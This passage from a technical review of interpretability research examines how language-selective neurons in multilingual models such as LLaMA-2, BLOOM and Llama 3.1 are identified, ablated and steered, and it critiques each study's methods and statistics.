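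That search covered one model and one pair of languages. In 2024 two groups extended it to more models and languages. They defined "language-specific" neurons differently, but both definitions measure selectivity.

### How LAPE picks its neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through a model and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. Call this rate p_k for language k. Dividing by the sum over all languages turns the rates into shares, and LAPE is the entropy of the shares:

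q_k = p_k / (p_1 + … + p_n)

LAPE = −(q_1 ln q_1 + … + q_n ln q_n)

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and on 5% of tokens in each of English, Spanish and Chinese. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.75, gives shares of 0.80 for French and about 0.067 for each of the other languages. The entropy of these shares is about 0.72 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron equally active in all four languages would have an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, and one active in a single language would have an entropy of 0.

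The division discards how active the neuron is overall. Rates of 0.006 and 0.0005 would also give 0.72, although such a neuron is rarely active. Tang and colleagues therefore pool the rates of all neurons in all languages, find the 95th percentile, and keep only neurons whose rate exceeds it in at least one language. In the largest LLaMA-2 model this threshold is 0.515. From the remaining neurons they select those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of the model's neurons. A selected neuron counts towards each language in which its rate exceeds the threshold, so some neurons count towards two or more.

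Because of the 1% quota, LAPE labels the same proportion of neurons language-specific in every model, however specialised the model is. Researchers can therefore use it to compare models only by where these neurons lie and how they divide among the languages.

### BLOOM and LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues applied LAPE to BLOOM 7B and to three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, whose training text was about 90% English. Each of the other languages they tested made up at most 0.16% of that text. The table adds up the counts they published for each layer.

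| | BLOOM 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 445 | 95 | 161 | 836 |
| Chinese | 653 | 583 | 1,168 | 5,153 |
| French | 680 | 1,022 | 1,583 | 6,082 |
| Spanish | 918 | 838 | 1,255 | 6,154 |
| Vietnamese | 551 | 836 | 1,252 | 4,980 |
| Indonesian | 2,823 | 1,068 | 1,384 | 6,106 |
| Japanese | not tested | 582 | 1,435 | 5,216 |
| Share in the first two layers | 0% | 26% | 27% | 22% |

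The last seven of BLOOM's 30 layers contain 96% of its language-specific neurons, and the first ten layers contain ten of these neurons in total. In LLaMA-2, they are concentrated near the first and last layers. In the 70B version, the second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have roughly 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each.

English has the fewest language-specific neurons in all four models. Tang and colleagues suggest that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also finds the fewest for English across several models, and suggests that the large amount of English training text spreads the language over neurons with broader uses. The count may also be low because Wikipedia articles in every language contain English names and titles, so a neuron that responds to English words is active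 on all of them, which raises its entropy.

A language's share of the training text explains only part of the remaining differences. Indonesian has the smallest share of BLOOM's natural-language text among the six languages, at 1.4%, and by far the most language-specific neurons. But Vietnamese, with 3%, has fewer than French or Spanish, which both have larger shares.

Tang and colleagues write that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in one language instead of responding to several, but their own counts don't show this. Dividing each column's total by the number of neurons selected gives an average of 1.43 languages per neuron at 7B, 1.49 at 13B and 1.51 at 70B. The share in the first two layers also changes little with size.

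### Switching the neurons off and on

To test whether these neurons matter, Tang and colleagues set their activations to zero. In LLaMA-2 7B, removing one language's neurons in this way raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) mostly in that language. The main exception was Chinese and Japanese, which share about a quarter of their neurons. Removing the neurons for either one also raised perplexity in the other. Selecting neurons by average activation instead of activation rate separated languages less cleanly, and removing Indonesian neurons chosen this way also made the model worse at Spanish.

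They also had LLaMA-2 70B answer open-ended questions in each language, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. These are the scores for four of the languages:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.16 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.42 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.56 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.59 |
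| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.34 |
| Indonesian | 3.67 | 3.10 | 2.67 | 2.84 |

Removing a language's own neurons hurts performance in that language more than removing any other set, and much more than removing random neurons, so the neurons are necessary as a group. However, the sets are not separable, because removing the Spanish neurons hurts French almost as much as removing the French ones, and removing any set in the table lowers performance in all four languages by more than random removal does.

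Switching neurons on also changed the output language. LLaMA-2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text increased the share of answers in Indonesian from 40% to 99%. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60% to 97%, though the quality score fell slightly. This is good evidence that the neurons affect the output language, but weaker evidence that they hold the model's knowledge of that language, because a neuron that only made Indonesian tokens more likely near the output would have the same effect.

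### Neurons as classifiers

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how well each neuron's activation identifies texts in a given language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese) and averaged the neuron's activation over each text. To test a neuron for French, they ranked all 3,000 texts by this average and computed the ranking's average precision. This can be calculated by going down the ranking, noting at each French text what fraction of the texts so far are French, and taking the mean of these fractions. The score is 1 if all the French texts come first, about 0.17 if the order is random, and about 0.09 if they all come last.

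The method keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons for each language. For French, the lowest-scoring neurons are those whose activation reliably drops on French text. LAPE would usually miss these, since a neuron with an activation rate of 0.60 in three languages and 0.05 in French has an entropy of 1.19, not far below the maximum of 1.39.

The two methods can also give different results when a neuron's activation differs only slightly between languages. If a neuron averages 0.30 on every French text and 0.29 on every other text, its average precision for French is 1, the highest possible score. Yet it may be active equally often in all six languages, which LAPE would treat as no specialisation. Kojima and colleagues also include neurons in the attention part of each layer, not just the feed-forward part, as *NeuronMoE* (2026) points out. By their count, BLOOM 1.7B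 has 442,368 neurons, more than twice the number in its feed-forward layers.

In every version of XGLM, BLOOM and LLaMA-2 that they tested, most of the selected neurons were in the first and last few layers. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found none near the input in BLOOM. The two groups used different sizes of BLOOM, but their results more likely disagree because they defined these neurons differently. An early neuron in BLOOM can be active for every language while its activity still varies reliably with the language.

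Kojima and colleagues report that any two languages share less than 5% of their neurons. In the smallest XGLM, French and Chinese share the most, 93 out of 2,000, compared with 57 for French and Spanish. The method makes low overlap likely because the test for French counts Spanish texts as negative examples, and vice versa. A neuron that responds equally to both languages therefore scores only about 0.5 on each test and ranks below neurons that respond to just one.

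They then fixed the selected neurons at their median values for a target language and had the model generate 100 texts without a prompt. Averaged over the six languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM 564M, from 12% to 93% in BLOOM 1.7B, and from 15% to 36% in LLaMA-2 7B. For Chinese in BLOOM, fixing only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons produced Chinese 1% of the time, compared with 89% for the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons.

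BLOOM also went from never writing German or Japanese, which were not among its training languages, to writing them in 86% and 97% of cases. The German neurons could make both BLOOM 1.7B and LLaMA-2 7B write in German, but only LLaMA-2 could then translate into it. When Kojima and colleagues asked for a translation without naming the target language, fixing these neurons made BLOOM answer in German 56% of the time, but its BLEU score stayed at 1.3. The same intervention raised LLaMA-2's BLEU score from 2.6 to 17.7.

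### Later models lose the early group

The finding that language-selective neurons are concentrated in both the early and late layers comes from models that are now several generations old. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to four newer models in 21 languages: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, and the 8B and 32B versions of Aya Expanse, a family built to be multilingual. In all four, language-selective neurons are concentrated in the later layers. In Llama 3.1, most lie between layers 17 and 28, with only small peaks around layers 3–4 and 8–9.

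Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, ran LAPE on Llama 3.1 8B with the seven languages that Tang and colleagues had used, again with 100 million Wikipedia tokens for each. By their counts, the first two layers contain under 1% of the language-specific neurons, compared with 26% in LLaMA-2 7B, which also has 32 layers. The last ten layers contain 73%, compared with 51%. Because the languages were the same, they don't explain the difference. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, likewise found a group of these neurons in the early layers of LLaMA-2 but not in those of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 or Gemma 3. On this measure, BLOOM resembles the later models and LLaMA-2 is the exception. NeuronMoE, from 2026, still relies on the older picture to set how much extra capacity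 each layer gets.

Tang and colleagues attribute the language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2's early layers to its training mix. In their account, the early layers convert every language into a shared space close to English, and the last layers convert it back. Consistent with this, translations of the same text have similar hidden states in the middle layers of LLaMA-2 70B and dissimilar ones at both ends. A model with a more balanced mix, such as BLOOM, might need less conversion at the start. But Llama 3.1 has no large group of these neurons in its early layers, even though only about 5% of its training text was not in English. If the mix is responsible, the amount of text in other languages must matter more than its share.

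Gurgurov and colleagues mention architecture as another possible cause. That might separate BLOOM from LLaMA-2, but Llama 3.1 8B keeps most of LLaMA-2's design.

The tokeniser is a better candidate, though none of these papers tests it. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, compared with about 128,000 for Llama 3.1 and about 250,000 for BLOOM. A smaller vocabulary splits words into more pieces, so the first layers of LLaMA-2 may need neurons that put each language's words back together. Vietnamese, which has many accented letters, fits this explanation, with the most first-layer neurons in LLaMA-2 7B (274). Chinese and Japanese fit less well, because the tokeniser fragments them too but they have only about 110 each, half as many as French.

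Some of the contrast may also come from the 1% quota. Nearly half the neurons selected in BLOOM respond to Indonesian, and almost all of these are in late layers. If a model has thousands of strongly selective neurons near the output, they fill the quota and leave no room for moderately selective ones near the input. This explanation is more plausible because Kojima and colleagues did find early neurons in BLOOM. Counting all neurons below a fixed entropy would show how much of the contrast is due to the quota.

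Gurgurov and colleagues also found that the lists of neurons for related languages overlap heavily. In Llama 3.1, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, about two thirds of each list. Languages in non-Latin scripts have longer lists and share few neurons with the others, so script probably accounts for some of what looks like specialisation by language.

Steering still works in these models, but not every time. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 six simple questions in one language and tried to make it answer in another. They set the first language's neurons to zero and added the second language's average activations to that language's neurons. With lists covering 5% of all neurons, this succeeded 55% of the time. Replacing the activations instead of adding to them succeeded 43% of the time. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were among the easier targets, and languages with little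 training text were harder.

### Neurons that serve many languages

LAPE and average precision both measure differences between languages, so they can't show how much shared neurons contribute. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) sorted neurons by how many languages activate them. They gave BLOOMZ 7B, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions, the same test questions in ten languages. For each question, they called a neuron "all-shared" if its activation on the last token was above zero in all ten languages, "partial-shared" if it was above zero in two to nine, "specific" if in only one, and "non-activated" if in none.

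On a test of logical inference, about 10% of neurons were all-shared, 10% partial-shared and 3% specific. Switching off the specific ones left accuracy on the German questions almost unchanged, at 41.7% instead of 41.8%. Switching off the all-shared ones reduced it to 3.5%. (Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%, so the model had presumably stopped producing valid answers at all.)

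This doesn't contradict the ablations by Tang and colleagues, because the two studies define "specific" differently. A neuron can be active for only the German version of one question by chance, and Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron keeps its type across all the questions in a test. LAPE instead averages over 100 million tokens per language. The comparison also unfairly favours the all-shared neurons, because they are by definition active on the question at hand, and removing a tenth of a model's neurons from among the active ones would damage most abilities.

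The random control is less reassuring than Wang and colleagues suggest. In a second test, which used facts supplied in the prompt, switching off a random 5% of neurons cut accuracy in Russian from 30.6% to 0.8%, a larger fall than switching off the all-shared neurons caused. Their other results are easier to accept. BLOOMZ had more all-shared neurons than plain BLOOM, and there was no clear trend with model size between 0.56 and 7.1 billion parameters. In the upper layers, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French, which is at odds with the similarities between related languages in LAPE's lists.

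Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, identified neurons by the effect of removing them rather than by their activation. A neuron belongs to a language if removing it changes the model's output by more than a set amount on every sample sentence in that language. "Shared" neurons belong to all six languages in the study, and each language's remaining neurons are called "exclusive". Across 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each group made up roughly 0.3% of all neurons.

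The balance shifts towards the shared group in newer models. In Qwen1.5 and the first LLaMA, removing shared or exclusive neurons did comparable damage. In Qwen2.5, removing the shared ones often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models rely on a core that belongs to no language. Their term "exclusive" overstates the contrast, since it includes a neuron that five of the six languages need. The correlation of 0.92 that they report between sharing and multilingual skill is an average over groups of similar models, some with only three members. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that the neurons on LAPE's lists are a small part of how newer models handle many languages. (*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) follows the same question through BLOOM's training.)

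### What activation counts leave out

A neuron's LAPE score depends on which other languages are in the test. Suppose a neuron has an activation rate of 0.60 in both French and Spanish and 0.05 in English and Chinese. Its entropy is 0.96, so it ranks as less language-specific than the neuron at 0.72 from the earlier example. If Spanish is left out of the test, the same neuron scores 0.51 and looks like a French neuron.

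Counting activations above zero also ignores their size and treats a neuron with a negative activation as inactive. In BLOOM and the Llama models, negative activations are small but not zero, so they still affect the output. The Llama models also multiply each activation by a second number, which can reverse its sign. Mondal and colleagues therefore replaced the zero threshold with the 90th percentile of a neuron's activations, and the resulting list shared almost no neurons with LAPE's. However, as they write the formula, it compares each neuron with its own 90th percentile in the same language. Every neuron exceeds that threshold a tenth of the time, so the formula can't rank them.

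A model can have many neurons for a language it handles poorly. Of the 21 languages that Gurgurov and colleagues tested in Llama 3.1, Tibetan has the most neurons, with 1,492, and English the fewest, with 61. On a four-choice reading test, the model gets 32% right in Tibetan, little better than guessing, and 85% in English. Many of the "Tibetan" neurons may respond to unfamiliar characters rather than to Tibetan itself.

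Wikipedia articles in different languages also cover different subjects, so a neuron that responds to Indonesian place names would be mistaken for one that responds to the Indonesian language. Namazifard and Galke tried to separate language from culture by also running LAPE on texts about six cultures. On average, 43% of the neurons they found for a culture were also among those found for its language. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, so *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applies LAPE to learned features, which are combinations of activations that are each meant to represent one thing.

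LAPE also misses some important neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM3 3B that LAPE had not selected. In nearly every case, removing these neurons hurt the model more in the corresponding language than removing the neurons that only LAPE had selected.

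## What happens when language-selective neurons are removed

Tang and colleagues found that the neurons LAPE selects in LLaMA-2 were necessary as a group but could not be separated by language. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024), whose models include BLOOM 7.1B, reports a cleaner separation. Removing neurons that scored more than two standard deviations above average on a language raised perplexity sharply in that language and hardly at all in the others.

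Later studies disagree far more widely, with results ranging from no harm to the loss of nearly all ability in the language. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies replace the neurons' activations with different values and use different tests to measure the harm.

### Choosing neurons by their contribution

A neuron's activation alone doesn't show how much it affects the output, so *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) ranks neurons by "relevance". The method starts with the score the model gives its output and distributes it backwards through the layers. Each unit receives a share proportional to its contribution, and the shares in every layer add up to the same total.

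Running many texts in one language through the model gives each neuron a distribution of relevance values R, one per text. Le and Li summarise the distribution by its kurtosis:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here μ is the mean of R and σ is its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together and a few lie far away. A neuron whose relevance is 10 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A neuron whose relevance alternates between 9 and 10 has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. CRANE looks for neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others.

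Ranking neurons by kurtosis is an odd way to look for necessary ones, because a neuron that contributed heavily to every Vietnamese sentence would have low kurtosis and CRANE would miss it. Le and Li use the ranking only to pick candidates, and accept that other statistics might find different ones. Their evidence comes from the next step, where they set the candidates' outputs to zero and test the model.

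A score called LangSpec-F1 summarises the harm. Δ_target is the drop in the target language's test score, Δ_other is the largest drop in any other language, and S_target is the target language's score before the ablation. Improvements count as drops of zero.

precision = Δ_target / (Δ_target + Δ_other)

recall = Δ_target / S_target

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-2 7B on three four-choice tests: MMLU (exams in English), C-Eval (exams in Chinese) and the Vietnamese part of Belebele (a reading test). The random rows give the accuracy after removing randomly chosen neurons, as many as the other methods remove.

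| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| English, LAPE | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
| Chinese, LAPE | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Vietnamese, LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| English, CRANE | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| Chinese, CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| Vietnamese, CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
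| Random, for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

Removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowers the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points and the English score by 10.6. Precision is therefore 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6), or 0.58, and recall is 14.9 / 37.2, or 0.40, which gives a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47. LAPE's neurons score close to zero because removing them has almost no effect. Le and Li conclude that a neuron can be selective for a language without being necessary for it.

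CRANE's neurons matter, at least for English and Vietnamese, but the table is poor evidence that they can be separated by language. Guessing would get 25% on each test, and the intact model scored only 20.8 points above that in English, 9.7 in Chinese and 12.2 in Vietnamese. Removing the "English" neurons eliminates 53% of that margin in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese. Removing the "Chinese" neurons harms English and Vietnamese more than Chinese, and random neurons get a better score.

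LangSpec-F1 doesn't show this because recall rises with any kind of damage. A model reduced to guessing in all three languages would score 0.53 for English, well above CRANE's 0.33. It would score 0.35 for Vietnamese and 0.30 for Chinese.

The chat version of the same model provides better evidence for separability. Le and Li removed from it the neurons they had found in the base version. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 40.7% to 28.7%, while English and Chinese each lost less than 3 points. But removing the English neurons again lowered accuracy more in Vietnamese (7.0 points) than in English (3.1).

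The multiple-choice tests may also be wrong for LAPE's neurons, since picking one of four letters doesn't require the model to write Vietnamese. Tang and colleagues had measured perplexity and written answers. However, Le and Li also scored written answers, and LAPE's Vietnamese and Chinese neurons still made no difference in the base model. This conflicts with Tang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2 70B, and the difference in model size is only one possible reason.

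### Zero or the average on other languages

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is one way to remove it, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not necessarily a neutral value for the model. Researchers have also replaced the activation with the neuron's average, its activation on a different input, or the constant that does the least damage. The choice affects results in image classifiers too. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did much less damage than fixing them at their averages.

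For language neurons, the choice can reverse the result. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* picks neurons by comparing the full distribution of their activations in each language, including negative values. For two languages with activation densities p₁ and p₂, it computes the area that the two curves share:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(v), p₂(v)) dv

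The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method then divides the seven test languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If that overlap falls below a threshold, the method assigns the neuron to the smaller group, which may contain one language or several.

The next table shows how much, in nats, the loss on Wikipedia text in each language rises when neurons for that language alone are removed from Llama 3.1 8B. "Average" means the neuron's average activation on the other six languages.

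| | LAPE, zero | LAPE, average | Overlap method, zero | Overlap method, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 0.239 | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |

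The 188 English neurons seem useless when set to zero and vital when set to their average on other languages. Their activations explain why. On English text they average 0.05, and on the other languages 0.69. Take a single neuron with exactly these averages:

| | Change on English text | Change on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | −0.05 | −0.69 |
| Set to 0.69 | +0.64 | 0 |

This "English" neuron is selective for English only in the sense that it is almost inactive on English text. Zeroing it therefore barely affects English, but affects French about fourteen times as much. Setting it to 0.69 instead changes English by 0.64 and leaves the other languages unchanged.

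Whether English needs a neuron whose average on English is negative depends on what counts as removing it. Forcing the neuron up does harm, so English evidently depends on it staying low, which is different from depending on something the neuron supplies. In a steering experiment that supports this reading, setting such English neurons to their averages on other languages, while also adjusting the target language's own neurons, moved the output from English into the requested language 75% of the time. The same procedure with LAPE's neurons succeeded 1% of the time. The neurons with negative averages seem to push the model away from English, so the average ablation switches on a signal for "not English".

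The same explanation doesn't cover Spanish, although the paper treats English as the only real exception. The Spanish neurons' activations average 1.17 on Spanish and −0.01 on other languages, so replacing them with zero or with the average should have nearly the same effect. Yet the damage from the two replacements differs elevenfold for Spanish and fourfold for French. The averages may hide a few neurons that behave like the English ones, since about a dozen of the 616 Spanish neurons have a negative average on Spanish. Ablating only those neurons would test this.

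Large changes might damage a model regardless of which neurons they affect, so the study also moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 nats, compared with an average of 1.198 for the selected neurons. Removing the selected neurons raised the loss on other languages by only 0.006 on average. By this measure, the neurons are necessary and separable. The pattern also held in Llama 3.1 70B and in Aya-23-8B, a model built to be multilingual.

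Chinese is the exception, because only 27 neurons separate it from all six other languages. Another 232 separate Chinese and Japanese together from the rest. Setting these to their average values on the other languages raised the loss by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. So Llama 3.1 has neurons that are needed for Chinese, but most of them are also used for Japanese. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) also found that removing a language's shared neurons along with its exclusive ones did more harm than removing the exclusive ones alone.

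The ablation harmed reading comprehension less than text prediction. It raised loss by 1.2 nats, which more than triples perplexity, but lowered average accuracy on the Belebele reading comprehension test by only 4.9 points from 47.0%, about a fifth of the margin over guessing. Accuracy on a test of written arithmetic problems fell by 9.4 points. The other languages lost no more than 0.2 points on average on either test.

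### Trying to improve a language through its neurons

If these neurons held much of a model's ability in a language, adjusting them should help where the model is weak. Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of two tasks, XNLI and XQuAD, and then tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. During the tests, the researchers fixed the target language's neurons at values typical of that language, such as their averages on Wikipedia.

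On XNLI, no setting improved accuracy in Vietnamese, Hindi or Urdu by more than 0.6 points, and several lowered it. On XQuAD, setting the neurons that LAPE identified as Chinese in Llama 3.1 to their average values for Chinese cut the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%. The score that gives partial credit for overlapping words fell much less, from 77.5 to 62.8, so many answers probably contained the right words with something added. The largest gain, from 56% to 61%, came from neurons selected by the flawed 90th-percentile method, so it is weak evidence about language neurons.

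Mondal and colleagues also tried training only the language neurons in the feed-forward layers. Llama 3.1 then scored 80.1% on Vietnamese XNLI, the same as when they trained random neurons instead. But they trained the attention layers in every condition, so training the neurons may have added little.

They suggest that zero is not a true "off" value, because zeroing raised perplexity without much harm to the tasks. The harm was small on XNLI but not on XQuAD, where zeroing the neurons LAPE identified lowered the share of exact answers in all six combinations of model and language. The smallest drop was from 41% to 32% (Vietnamese in Llama 3.1), and the largest was from 47% to 14% (Chinese in Mistral Nemo).

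The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. In XNLI the model picks one of three labels, while in XQuAD it has to produce words in the target language. Removing neurons that help a model write Chinese would therefore damage its XQuAD performance and mostly spare its XNLI performance. The same difference would also explain why the neurons found with LAPE had so little effect on Le and Li's four-choice tests.

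### Why languages might come apart when subjects do not

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, asked when training produces removable parts. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and program code with four areas of school knowledge, such as biomedicine and quantitative reasoning. They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B.

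A neuron's share for each of the four domains is the average size of its activation in that domain divided by the sum of its averages across all four, so a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 in each. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 0.60 for one language or for code. None of 939,008 neurons had a share that high for a school subject, even though a linear classifier could identify the subject from the model's hidden states more than 85% of the time.

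Armstrong and colleagues then zeroed the 2% of neurons most selective for each domain and subtracted the effect of zeroing random ones. The average rise in loss on the matching language (or code) ranged from 1.82 to 3.37 nats across models, while the loss on the others hardly changed. In Mistral 7B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000, and the loss on English by 0.01. These sets are large, about 9,200 neurons in Mistral, but removing a quarter as many still raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats. Zeroing neurons that are strongly active in a language can evidently do great damage.

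Armstrong and colleagues' explanation is that training text is already divided by language. Chinese and English sentences have few tokens in common, so learning from one mostly changes weights that the other rarely uses. Questions about biology and physics share English grammar and much of their vocabulary, so learning from either keeps changing the same weights. This is plausible, but they inferred it from models that were already trained. Testing it would mean training models on text with different amounts of token overlap.

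The contrast between languages and subjects is also less sharp than it looks. They measured the effect on languages by loss and the effect on subjects by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, a kind of test on which removing LAPE's language neurons had no effect. Removing a subject's neurons also lowered accuracy more in that subject (by 0.12 to 0.18) than in the others (by 0.03 to 0.08). If these are fractions of 1, as the test's size of about a thousand questions suggests, accuracy in the matching subject fell by 12 to 18 percentage points.

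*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) adds to the doubt. It selects neurons in Qwen2.5 32B by their effect on the output and finds that removing a domain's neurons hurts that domain most in every case. The result holds whether the neurons' activations are replaced with zero, their average or their values on a contrasting input.

The main weakness of the evidence on languages is the choice of Spanish and Chinese, neither of which has a close relative in the test. Removing Spanish neurons without harming Chinese doesn't show that Portuguese would also be unharmed, and the Spanish neurons that Tang and colleagues removed were not separable from French.

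Removing the code neurons cut accuracy on English arithmetic problems by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons. Removing the Spanish neurons had little effect. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered Llama 3.2's accuracy by another 10 points, but the test had only 150 problems, so that drop could be chance.

### Shared parameters and brain recordings

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, removed individual parameters rather than whole neurons, from six models of the LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned each model separately on English, Chinese and French literature, and scored every parameter θ in each language by

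importance = |θ| × Σ |∂loss/∂θ|

with the sum running over the training steps. The 1% of parameters with the highest total over the three languages formed a "core". The 1% that ranked much higher in one language than in either of the others formed that language's own set. Cui and colleagues then set one of these groups to zero at a time.

One study measured the effect using brain scans of 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French, who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about 100 minutes. For each small region of the brain, a linear model predicted the recorded activity from the language model's last-layer hidden states for the same words. Removing the shared core reduced the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 60% on average. Removing a language's own parameters had a smaller effect. In the Mistral 8B model, this effect was largest for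 listeners who spoke that language. Removing either the English or the French parameters affected English and French speakers more than Chinese speakers.

The core result shows less about shared processing than it seems to, because ablating the core wrecks the model. The perplexity of Qwen2.5 7B on English rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than picking tokens at random from its vocabulary. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states from such a model would predict almost anything less well, and they propose comparing ablations that do equal damage to the model's predictions. Their "core" score also adds up importance without subtracting what any text requires, so the core may consist largely of weights the network needs to function.

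The language-specific result is more informative. It suggests that the languages are partly separable, with more spillover between English and French than between either of them and Chinese. Measuring the loss in each language after each ablation would have tested this more directly than brain recordings do.

### Retraining the last layers

If language neurons mainly help a model write in a language, retraining the layers near the output should be enough to control which language it writes. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) tried this with BLOOM 7.1B and Qwen-3-32B in *LinguaMap*. When the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, both models often answered in the wrong language. On MMLU questions of this kind, Qwen used the right language 8% of the time and BLOOM 29%.

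The last layers were a natural target for neuron removal because the representations of different languages diverge there. In BLOOM's middle layers, the hidden states of English prompts and their translations have a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99. From layer 24 to layer 30 the similarity falls, reaching 0.36 for English and Arabic. Nearly all of BLOOM's LAPE neurons are in these layers. In Qwen-3-32B, the languages begin to diverge only after layer 55.

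Tamo and colleagues retrained only the last layer of BLOOM and the last two layers of Qwen on about 2,000 worked answers to business questions. The table gives results on MMLU subjects other than business, with English instructions.

| | Qwen: right language | Qwen: correct | BLOOM: right language | BLOOM: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.4% | 60.5% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| All layers retrained | 99.9% | 78.8% | 99.9% | 33.7% |
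| Last layers retrained | 99.6% | 74.4% | 98.7% | 21.1% |
| Random layers retrained | 98.3% | 1.7% | 55.6% | 0.0% |

In Qwen, a small change near the output fixes the language of the model's answers and keeps its ability to answer. The BLOOM results can't establish whether that ability is kept, because the model's accuracy was already below the 25% expected from guessing before the retraining.

The results don't show that control over the output language is located only in those layers. Retraining layers in many other places could also repair a scrambled model, and the comparison with random layers is unconvincing. An accuracy near zero on a four-choice test means the model no longer gave usable answers, which may reflect the training settings rather than the choice of layers. The similarity in the middle layers could not have changed, because information flows only forwards and Tamo and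 colleagues had frozen every layer below the ones they retrained. They nevertheless cite the unchanged similarity as evidence that the retraining left shared processing intact.

A single neuron probably does not set a model's output language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found many language-specific neurons spread through the model it examined, but none that controlled the output language by itself.

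### Which of the four claims hold for neurons

Every method finds neurons whose activations differ reliably between languages, so neither decodability nor selectivity is in dispute. These neurons are not always more active for their language, since an English neuron can be distinguished by its low activation on English text.

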